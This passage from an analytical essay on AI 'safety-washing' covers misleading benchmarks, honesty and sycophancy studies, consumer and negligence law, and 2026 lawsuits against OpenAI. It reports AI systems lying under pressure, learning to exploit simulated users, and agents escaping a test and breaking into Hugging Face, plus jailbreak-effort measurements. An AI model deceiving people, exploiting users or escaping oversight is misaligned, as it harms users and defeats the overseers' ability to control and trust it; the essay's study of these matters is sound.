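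The paper's clearest example of a misleading measure concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 95% of the time and always says it is 85% sure. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is off by 10 points. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.24 and the second about 0.06. This happens because the score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. For the second model, that is 0.01 + 0.0475. Across language models, rankings by Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201. A company could therefore report a better "calibration score" for a model that had become worse at judging its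 own confidence.

Ren and colleagues blame three processes for safety-washing. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research. Companies want good publicity, particularly when regulators are watching. And researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often they happen, and the first requires no dishonesty.

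The correlations show that a company could pass off a larger model as safety progress, but whether one did depends on what it announced. The paper names one developer, Google DeepMind, for presenting results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The test's designers had included that part only for comparison, as ordinary question answering. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, not a deception.

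### When capability brings safety with it

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important. For example, more capable agents might delete fewer of their customers' files because they understand instructions better. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve in this way, but argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to the people making models more capable, and work on problems that will persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, adds that safety researchers may have little computing power if AI begins to automate AI research, so they shouldn't waste it.

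A high correlation therefore doesn't make a safety claim false, but it does affect how much credit the company's safety work deserves. Suppose a company's old agent wrongly deleted 30 files per 1,000 jobs and its new one deletes 15. Agents that are just as capable, but had no special safety training, delete 20. Then:

differential safety progress = expected deletions − actual deletions = 20 − 15 = 5

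The claim "We halved wrongful deletions" is true, but the safety work accounts for only 5 of the 15 files saved. Greater capability would have saved the other 10 anyway, which matters to a funder who paid for the safety work, though a customer has no reason to care.

It is hard to establish that the expected number is 20. Newer models are usually more capable, but they have often had more safety training too. A reader of the post objected that this could produce a high correlation between capability and safety scores even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader also pointed out that researchers could make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing models with a lot of safety training. One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations don't show causation and may not hold for later models, but are a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist.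 This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open the possibility that safety training produced part of the correlation, in which case a company that advertises the score may be advertising real safety work.

Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If five models score between 90.1 and 90.5 in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1, but nobody could credibly call a difference of 0.4 points a breakthrough. The author agreed that the paper could have been more explicit about this.

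A more direct approach is to test the same model with and without a safety technique. The paper warns that researchers have agreed on rules like this before and then gradually stopped following them, because using a better model is an easier way to raise a popular score.

Some outside monitors now report safety and capability separately. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a risk index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Concordia AI, which runs a similar platform in China, compared models from 15 developers in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that reasoning models were far more capable than others but about as safe. Concordia's index of biological risk still reached a record, 38% above the previous year's. A steady safety score can hide growing danger. For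 example, a new model may refuse nine dangerous requests out of ten, as its predecessor did, but give much more useful help with the tenth.

In other cases, greater capability seems to make behaviour itself worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack.

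The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a closer measure of its effect on risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined.

### When a low correlation means little

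Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that don't track capability. But they also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. For example, a test that gave every model a random score would also have a low correlation with capability.

A real example comes from R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the share of safe records a model correctly calls safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with a test of general knowledge. A model could get a perfect score on this measure by calling every record safe, so the low correlation doesn't show that R-Judge is independent of capability. An overall R-Judge score that also covered unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the same test.

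Wang and colleagues also show how easily a correlation based on a few models can mislead. Among the first seven models they tested, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Even in the invented example with five models, a correlation as strong as 0.9 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

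The best test so far of the low-correlation benchmarks is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Eshuijs and colleagues further trained 11 of the smaller models from the 2024 paper in three simulated settings. Some simulated users rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to take up smoking, but a model could also earn high rewards by being safe and pleasant. The researchers then checked whether scores on seven safety benchmarks, none of which had risen strongly with capability, predicted which models would learn to exploit those users.

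Safety benchmark scores mostly didn't predict how much models exploited users. Resistance to jailbreaks predicted almost nothing. A good sycophancy score went with much less exploitation when users asked a general chatbot for advice (a correlation of −0.87), but not when the chatbot was playing a therapist (0.31). Discrim-Eval scores were related to exploitation in two settings, but in opposite directions. More capable models exploited users less as therapists and more as general advisers. The models were small and the users were simulated, but the results are a good reason not to treat a safety benchmark's independence from capability as proof of its quality.

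Some of the same researchers tried to build a better benchmark for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It first puts a model under pressure to state a falsehood, for example by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. It then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). The benchmark improves on TruthfulQA, but its honesty score penalizes only lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

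*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. On bias and on refusing harmful requests, some pairs of benchmarks gave unrelated or even opposite rankings. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. But because the rankings differ, two companies could each truthfully claim to have the less biased model.

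The 2024 paper concluded that bias benchmarks were generally not prone to safety-washing, partly because BBQ's ambiguous questions showed a correlation of −0.373 with capability. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other measures of bias. In one question, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might say "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. The research since 2024 therefore supports the paper's warning that safety labels are unreliable, but gives less support to low correlation with capability as a remedy.

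### Failed experiments, luck and the distant future

Most research ideas fail. If safety-washing included all work labeled as safety that didn't make AI safer, most safety researchers would be guilty of it, and they would have good reason to attempt only what they already knew would work.

Defenders of an effect-based definition can answer that it should apply to claims, not projects, so a team that reports its failure isn't safety-washing because it misleads nobody. The definition still covers the careful company from the "safest yet" example, whose customers came to believe something false through no fault of the company's. Defenders can accept this, since a factory with a hidden leak pollutes a river whether or not the owner knows, and calling it pollution leaves open how much to blame the owner. But "safety-washing" is a less neutral word than "pollution". Many people hear it as a charge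 of lying, so the careful company would lose its good reputation over a fault it couldn't reasonably have found.

Effects also depend on luck. Suppose two companies adopt different safeguards, each with a 50% chance of preventing 100 accidents and a 50% chance of preventing none. Both companies announce that their safeguard will prevent 100 accidents, but only one safeguard works. Judged by effect, only the company whose safeguard failed has safety-washed, though both made the same claim on equally good evidence. Executives could also lie and turn out to be right by luck. They might call a model "our safest yet" while believing that their tests show the opposite, and if the tests are wrong, the announcement could be true.

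The best reply is to compare a claim with the evidence available when the company made it. By that standard, both companies overstated their case, because they could honestly promise only an even chance. The lying executives did too, since their evidence suggested the opposite. The careful company is probably cleared, provided its announcement didn't go beyond the software it had tested. This is a better definition, but it is no longer purely about effects, because it depends on whether the evidence justified what people came to believe. Someone could fail that test by being dishonest, biased or careless.

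The hardest objection to defining safety-washing by effect is that nobody may ever know how a piece of work affected long-run risk. Christiano's and his critic's estimates of how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT still differed by weeks, and neither could check. Even near-term harm is hard to judge from test scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how serious a failure is. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

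They suggest multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often users make that request. One model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, and hateful requests were nearly three times as common. By this estimate, the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones in every 100,000 queries. This is closer to a measure of risk than a refusal rate is, but it doesn't show what happens to anyone afterwards.

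Effects on belief are much easier to measure. Suppose the "safest yet" agent wrongly deletes 12 files per 1,000 jobs. The company could show its announcement to 100 customers, show another 100 only the price and features, and ask everyone to guess that number. If those who read the announcement guess 4 on average and the others guess 10, the announcement has put its readers' average guess six files further from the truth. If they guess 11, it has brought them closer. The company could run this test in a week, before publishing the announcement, and nobody would have to examine its motives or predict the future of AI.

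But the result would depend on who took part. Engineers may ignore the word "safest", while a small business may rely on it when choosing an AI system to handle its accounts. An effect-based definition must therefore also specify whose beliefs count, as consumer law already does.

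## Legal standards between intent and effect, and a test on hard cases

Whether a safety claim breaks consumer law depends on what a reasonable customer would believe. In other branches of law, liability depends on what the speaker knew or how much care they took. The same false claim can therefore be fraud, carelessness or an innocent mistake that the company only has to stop repeating.

### Fraud and carelessness

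In the 1880s a tramway company in Plymouth, England, told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam. It still needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, but the directors assumed this was a formality. The Board mostly refused, the company failed, and an investor, Henry Peek, sued the directors for fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the directors. To prove fraud, Peek had to show that they knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or made it recklessly, without caring whether it was true. The court found that they had believed it. Their belief didn't have to be reasonable, although the more absurd a belief is, the less likely a court is to accept that anyone held it.

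Recklessness in this sense is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. A publicist who writes "our safest yet" without asking about the tests could be committing fraud if the claim is false and customers lose money by relying on it. American courts can also find fraud when people know they lack the basis they claim to have, as when a company writes "our tests show" but has run none. But executives who have convinced themselves that their announcement is true are in the same position as the tramway directors.

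The following year, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act 1890, which made directors pay for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

Negligent misrepresentation applies a similar idea more widely. In much of the United States, a business that supplies false information to guide others in their own business can be liable for their losses if it didn't take reasonable care in gathering or communicating it. The test is what a careful company would have done, so nobody has to prove what the executives believed. A team that examined its 10 bad test results and none of its 10 good ones would have trouble defending itself. However, the rule usually protects only a limited group of people the business meant to guide. An accounting firm that asked the company about long jobs before buying its agent might recover its losses, but somebody who read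 the announcement online probably couldn't.

### What a reasonable customer would believe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, set out its test in the *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

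The FTC generally treats safety as something that affects people's choices. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. Sellers can make boasts that nobody takes seriously, and a company might argue that "our safest yet" is one. That argument is weak if the announcement compares the new model's file deletions with the previous model's, because customers will probably take the comparison literally.

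A separate FTC policy from 1984 requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider enough. A company without that basis breaks the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true.

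Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads the "average consumer" by giving false information, or by presenting correct information in a deceptive way, if this is likely to change what the consumer decides to buy. Courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't provide enough.

Care is no defence under this rule. An Austrian travel agency, Team4 Travel, advertised that only its customers could stay in certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, and the agency had checked that they hadn't taken other bookings, but some later gave rooms to a competitor. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that a false claim likely to influence consumers is misleading even if the trader was diligent. If the careful "safest yet" company sold to consumers,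 it would have no defence in the fact that its agent failed only with software that nobody had good reason to test.

A 2024 EU directive, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, tightened the rules on environmental claims. Sellers may not use vague praise such as "environmentally friendly" unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. They may not describe a whole product as green when only part of it is. If they make promises about future performance, they need a realistic public plan, and an independent expert must regularly check their progress. These rules don't cover AI safety. If similar ones did, a company couldn't call its agent "safe" just because it does well on short tasks, and Anthropic would need an outside expert to check the safety goals it now sets and assesses itself.

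A company that breaks a consumer rule innocently usually faces milder consequences than one that lied. A court can order it to drop the claim, but penalties depend more on fault. Florida's consumer law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California allows up to $2,500 without proof of intent, but judges must consider willfulness when they set the amount.

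### The 2026 cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) relies on nearly every standard a court could apply to a safety claim. It alleges deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and adds product liability claims that don't depend on how careful the company was.

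The legal consequences of a safety claim in OpenAI's marketing depend on which standard applies. The company said that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida says is false. If OpenAI knew it was false, the claim could be fraud. If OpenAI didn't know but should have, it could owe penalties. If it had every reason to believe the claim but reasonable parents were likely to be misled, the court could still order it to stop. Florida's fraud count alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" the truth, though "should have known" would ordinarily describe carelessness. OpenAI could also defend the wording "helps keep", because a product can help keep teenagers safe and still harm some of them.

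Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as undecided. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, in breach of state consumer protection laws. Some also seek a remedy far broader than corrected advertising, asking the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that these are aligned with human values.

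The states don't all use the same statutes. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska invokes its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on the design of online services for children. The Iowa petition accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use the chatbot, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). In an April letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), Iowa's lawyers had asked to hire an outside law firm to investigate "potential negligent, unfair, deceptive, or otherwise unlawful" conduct, without committing to one legal theory. They recommended paying the firm a contingent fee, normally a share of any money it wins, which gives it a stake in finding wrongdoing, just as OpenAI has a stake in finding its product safe.

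OpenAI answered that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). According to the same article, the states are following a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. Texas has brought a similar case (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Law360).

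The FTC has not gone as far. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises television reports, gives the legal basis as the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. By mid-October the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). It has not identified any claim by either company as deceptive.

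California's suit, filed on 16 November, deals most directly with statements about AI research rather than a consumer product. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. The office makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it doesn't claim to know them all first-hand.

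California uses two legal standards. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. California courts don't require intent for a practice to be "fraudulent" under this law, only that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a community shares. That claim depends mainly on harm and very little on what the company said.

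Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Those figures alone don't prove deception. Readers would have formed a false belief about how often OpenAI loses control if it presented the 27 as a full count, but might not have if it presented them as the most serious examples.

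Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack. The fact that other labs face the same challenge does not answer a charge of deception, because several companies can all mislead their customers. It is more relevant to a charge of carelessness, since courts often look at what others in an industry do. But a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

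No trial has tested any of these allegations about OpenAI.

### A definition based on care

Negligence law suggests a definition of safety-washing that falls between one based on intent and one based on effect. Under this definition, a safety claim is safety-washing if it is stronger than its evidence, is made without the care its consequences demand, and benefits the person or company making it.

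The benefit doesn't have to have caused the mistake. This is the main practical difference from an incentive-based definition, because critics can compare what a company tested with what it announced without working out why the two don't match. A company can also overstate the true evidence despite taking reasonable care, for example by relying on a respected laboratory's forged results.

Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion about the tugboats, gave a rough formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when

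B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a company wants to announce that its agent won't delete files without permission, but it hasn't tested the agent with accounting software. The test would cost $50,000, and there is a 2% chance that it would find a fault that would otherwise cost customers $10 million. The expected loss from skipping the test is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000, so skipping it is careless. If customers use the agent only to sort holiday photos and the fault would cost them $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000, and the company can reasonably skip the test.

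A company also has a cheaper precaution, which is to make a smaller claim. Adding "we haven't tested this with accounting software" costs nothing except perhaps a few sales. So a company that can't afford the evidence for a strong claim can nearly always afford to weaken the claim. This matters most for claims about catastrophic risk, where nobody can estimate P with any confidence and no test may exist at any price. A company in that position can still say that it doesn't know. (It might be wrong to release such a model at all, but that is a separate fault from misdescribing it.)

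### Five hard cases

The definitions agree about an executive who lies successfully. They come apart in less tidy cases:

1. Executives believe their tests show that a new agent deletes more files than the old one, and call it "our safest yet" anyway. The tests were faulty, and the claim is true.
2. A research team reports that its method prevents 30% of wrongful deletions on short jobs. The marketing staff take "on short jobs" for a technicality and leave it out without asking anyone. On long jobs the method does nothing.
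3. A company tests a safeguard carefully, publishes its data and limits, and reports that the safeguard halves deletions. A larger study later finds that it does nothing.
4. A company sells a program that summarises what AI agents have done. Customers buy it to save time. It also catches one wrongful deletion in 20, as the product page correctly states, but the advertisements call it "the safety layer for AI agents".
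5. A company once showed that its agent always asks before deleting a file. It has updated the agent four times since then without repeating the test. The staff sincerely repeat the claim, which the latest update has made false.

The table shows which cases count as safety-washing. "Effect" here means effect on customers' beliefs.

| Case | Intent-based | Incentive-based | Effect-based | Negligence-based |
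|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynical claim that happens to be true | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sincere team whose results marketing exaggerates | No | Probably | Yes | Yes for the company, no for the team |
| Careful study later refuted | No | No | Yes | No |
| Useful tool sold mainly as safety | No | Yes | Only if buyers expect too much | Only if buyers expect too much and the company should have known |
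| Sincere company that stopped checking | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Only the effect-based definition excludes the cynical executives, though an incentive-based definition would too if it required an error, as the narrower version of Habryka's does. The executives would probably not be liable for fraud either, since fraud requires a false statement. But they had no reasonable basis for what they said, which is enough to break the FTC's rule on evidence. The FTC's standard seems better here, because customers who learned how the executives had reached their announcement would be foolish to trust the next one, even though this one was true.

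When marketing exaggerates a sincere team's results, no one is at fault under an intent-based definition, which gives companies a reason to keep their marketing staff ignorant. Under a negligence-based definition, the company is responsible for checking its advertisements, and the researchers are at fault only if they see the advertisement and say nothing. Under an incentive-based definition, the case is probably safety-washing, though dropping three words can be ordinary carelessness. That classification would be more certain if the company's marketing staff often dropped limits and seldom dropped good news.

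Only the effect-based definition classes the careful study as safety-washing. That has some merit, since customers believed something false and the company should now withdraw the claim. A consumer court could reasonably order the withdrawal without deciding whether anyone was at fault. But if researchers are accused of safety-washing whenever a result fails to hold up, they have a reason to publish less, and other researchers need those results to find the mistakes.

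In practice, though, people may not apply a negligence-based definition fairly to this case. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of carelessness. They asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. They told others that the flood had happened, and a majority of that group judged the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. A critic who knows that a safeguard failed is in the second group's position. It would help to show outside experts only what the company knew on the day of its announcement and ask them, before they learn the outcome, whether that evidence supported the claim.

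The useful tool is the hardest case because every number the company gives is correct. Under an incentive-based definition, it would be too quickly classed as safety-washing. The company chose the word "safety" because it sells, but buyers who understand that the program catches one deletion in 20 have no grounds for complaint. The company could ask 100 buyers how many deletions in 20 they expect the program to catch. If they say one or two, the advertisement is harmless. If they say 15, the headline has misled them, and the correct figure on the product page doesn't excuse it. Because the survey is so cheap, a company that never ran one could hardly plead ignorance.

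The case of the company that stopped checking is the best argument for a negligence-based definition. Nobody there aims to mislead. Skipping the tests saved money, but the staff may simply have been busy, so an incentive-based definition gives no clear answer. An effect-based definition gives the right answer only once the claim is false, although the company was just as careless after the first three updates, when the claim was still true. If California's allegations about monitoring are true but OpenAI sincerely believed its assurances, its conduct would be close to this case. California, however, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed its models without adequate safeguards.

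A negligence-based definition has its own problems. AI companies don't yet have an agreed standard of care, so two competent critics could disagree about whether the same tests were enough. A company could also protect itself by making only claims too vague to check, such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do". Or it could keep evidence on file for every claim but never check whether its tests resemble what customers do. Keeping those files is easier for a large company with many lawyers than for a start-up. The definition also uses the same word for liars and careless people, so a critic who can show that the executives knew their agent deleted more files should say that they lied.

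## What mislabelling does to the vocabulary of safety

Using "safety-washing" for both liars and careless people makes the term less informative. Vaintrob thought that safety-washing would similarly make the word "safety" lose its meaning, and that people trying to make AI safer would lose track of what matters.

The signalling model describes one way this can happen: when any company can easily adopt a label, careless companies soon use it as well as careful ones. But a word can also become less informative while people use it honestly. Suppose ten groups say they work on AI safety, and nine of them work on preventing human extinction and one on bias. A few years later, 100 groups say they work on AI safety. Thirty work on extinction, 40 on present harms such as bias and privacy, and 30 on ordinary products that they have mislabelled.

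A donor who wants to prevent extinction and picks a safety group at random used to be right 90% of the time and is now right 30% of the time. Without the mislabelled groups, the donor would still be right only 43% of the time (30 out of 70), so most of the drop comes from groups that honestly use the word "safety" for work on other harms. For a donor who wants to reduce any kind of harm from AI, the success rate has fallen from 100% to 70%, entirely because of mislabelling.

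### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm gradually widen in meaning. Creep is vertical when people apply a word to milder cases, and horizontal when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. People later applied the word to single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep, and to adults at work and messages online, which is horizontal creep.

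In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, and "health" mainly means freedom from injury, death and severe psychological damage. People who discuss AI now also count new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, namely low mood and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli think much of this change happened because AI systems can do harm that older machines couldn't.

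Their evidence is a collection of examples. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the things it considered relevant to safety. Such examples show that people use "safety" broadly, but not how many do, or whether the same people once used it more narrowly.

Whether a new use of "safety" counts as creep also depends on where the word's history starts. If safety engineers used it first, extinction was added later. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) starts instead with debates about superintelligence in the mid-2000s, which would make disinformation the newer concern. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a third history in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024). She says that the foundational work always used a broad definition and that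 Britain tried to narrow it in 2023. Each history may be right about a different group of people, so complaints that somebody has stretched the word are partly disagreements about who used it first.

### What the counts show

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" reached 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and related words peaked that year at seven. In its early articles, OpenAI used "safety" mostly for research problems, and later it also used the word for incidents, compliance and committees. The counts are raw, so part of the rise in "safety" may only mean that OpenAI published more, but that wouldn't explain why "ethics" stayed so rare.

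Companies use the word "safety" more narrowly in their safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it in some form. A company's framework usually wouldn't hold back a model that failed on fairness or child safety, though a customer who has read the company's articles about them might assume it would.

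Silva and Oduro also had language models sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. The researchers fixed their definition of safety in advance, so they couldn't detect a change in the word's meaning. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Just 11% of the abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups other than catastrophic risk. These results would surprise anyone who expects "AI safety research" to be mostly about catastrophes, or mostly about people whom AI is hurting now.

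The labels still have some use, though. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied 6,442 papers on safety and ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Someone who knows a researcher's colleagues can therefore often guess what the researcher means by "safety". The vocabularies overlap more than the collaborations do, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

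### The case for a broad meaning

*What Is AI Safety?* argues that the field should include every project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common, and it should help reduce harm.
2. "Preventing catastrophe" doesn't explain what the research has in common, because much of it applies equally to smaller harms. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from.
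3. "Safety engineering" doesn't explain it either, because it leaves out theoretical work, such as arguments about whether AI systems would seek power.
4. A field that ranks projects by how much harm they should prevent will prevent more harm than one that rules some out in advance.
5. The broad definition is therefore the best one.

This definition still excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI could help people flourish, unless the research aims to reduce harm. And if work on extinction risk prevents the most harm, researchers who rank projects on their merits will still put it first.

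Silva and Oduro's study illustrates the second premise. Several papers had found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety measures caused the harm, but the papers presented it as an ethics issue. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. An engineer who reads only safety papers might never learn that a filter has this fault.

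The fourth premise is weaker, because people in a broad field might not rank projects on their merits. They might favour work on harms that are easy to measure or that voters care about. Albergotti asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also handling discrimination, carbon emissions and retraining for laid-off workers. He worries that political fights over bias would spoil efforts against bioweapons. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

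These are good reasons to keep separate teams and budgets, but weaker reasons to restrict the word. "Medicine" covers both acne and cancer, and hospitals still have separate departments. A broad word does little damage if people say which part of it they mean.

Suppose a company announces that 50 of its researchers work on safety. Four study whether models could escape human control, 16 study attacks on models, and 30 work on bias, privacy and users' wellbeing. The announcement is true on the broad meaning of safety, but a reader who assumes the narrow meaning will believe that 50 people are working to prevent a catastrophe. A narrow meaning can also help companies mislead people. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that a company could talk about safety, meaning only future catastrophes, while resisting effective regulation.

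### Stretching, disagreement and growth

Some people may blur a word's meaning on purpose. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefiting from its everyday associations, and retreating to the technical sense when challenged. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but in practice it often means training a model to do well on a rough measure of what people prefer.

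LaCroix and colleagues call an ambiguity "strategic" if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker is sincere. Their examples therefore don't prove that anybody stretched a word deliberately. A speaker whose meaning changes with the audience would be better evidence. Wilfley and colleagues found that 17.2% of OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics, compared with 3.8% of its web articles. The company seems to choose its words for its readers, as anyone who writes for academics does.

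Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti his "guess" was that people working on AI bias were trying to broaden every word for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. Nelson's history suggests a more innocent explanation, that they thought the word already covered what they did.

People can also disagree honestly about which harms matter. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things researchers mean when they call a system aligned: it does the tasks people give it, it doesn't make society worse, or it doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take over. These aims can conflict. A model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but the same improvement might make it better at deceiving the people who oversee it. So two honest researchers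 could disagree about whether a project helps alignment at all.

Other critics share Dobbe's complaint, drawn from safety engineering, that reliable software isn't necessarily safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with whether a system does what its builders intended. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls a similar change "safety revisionism".

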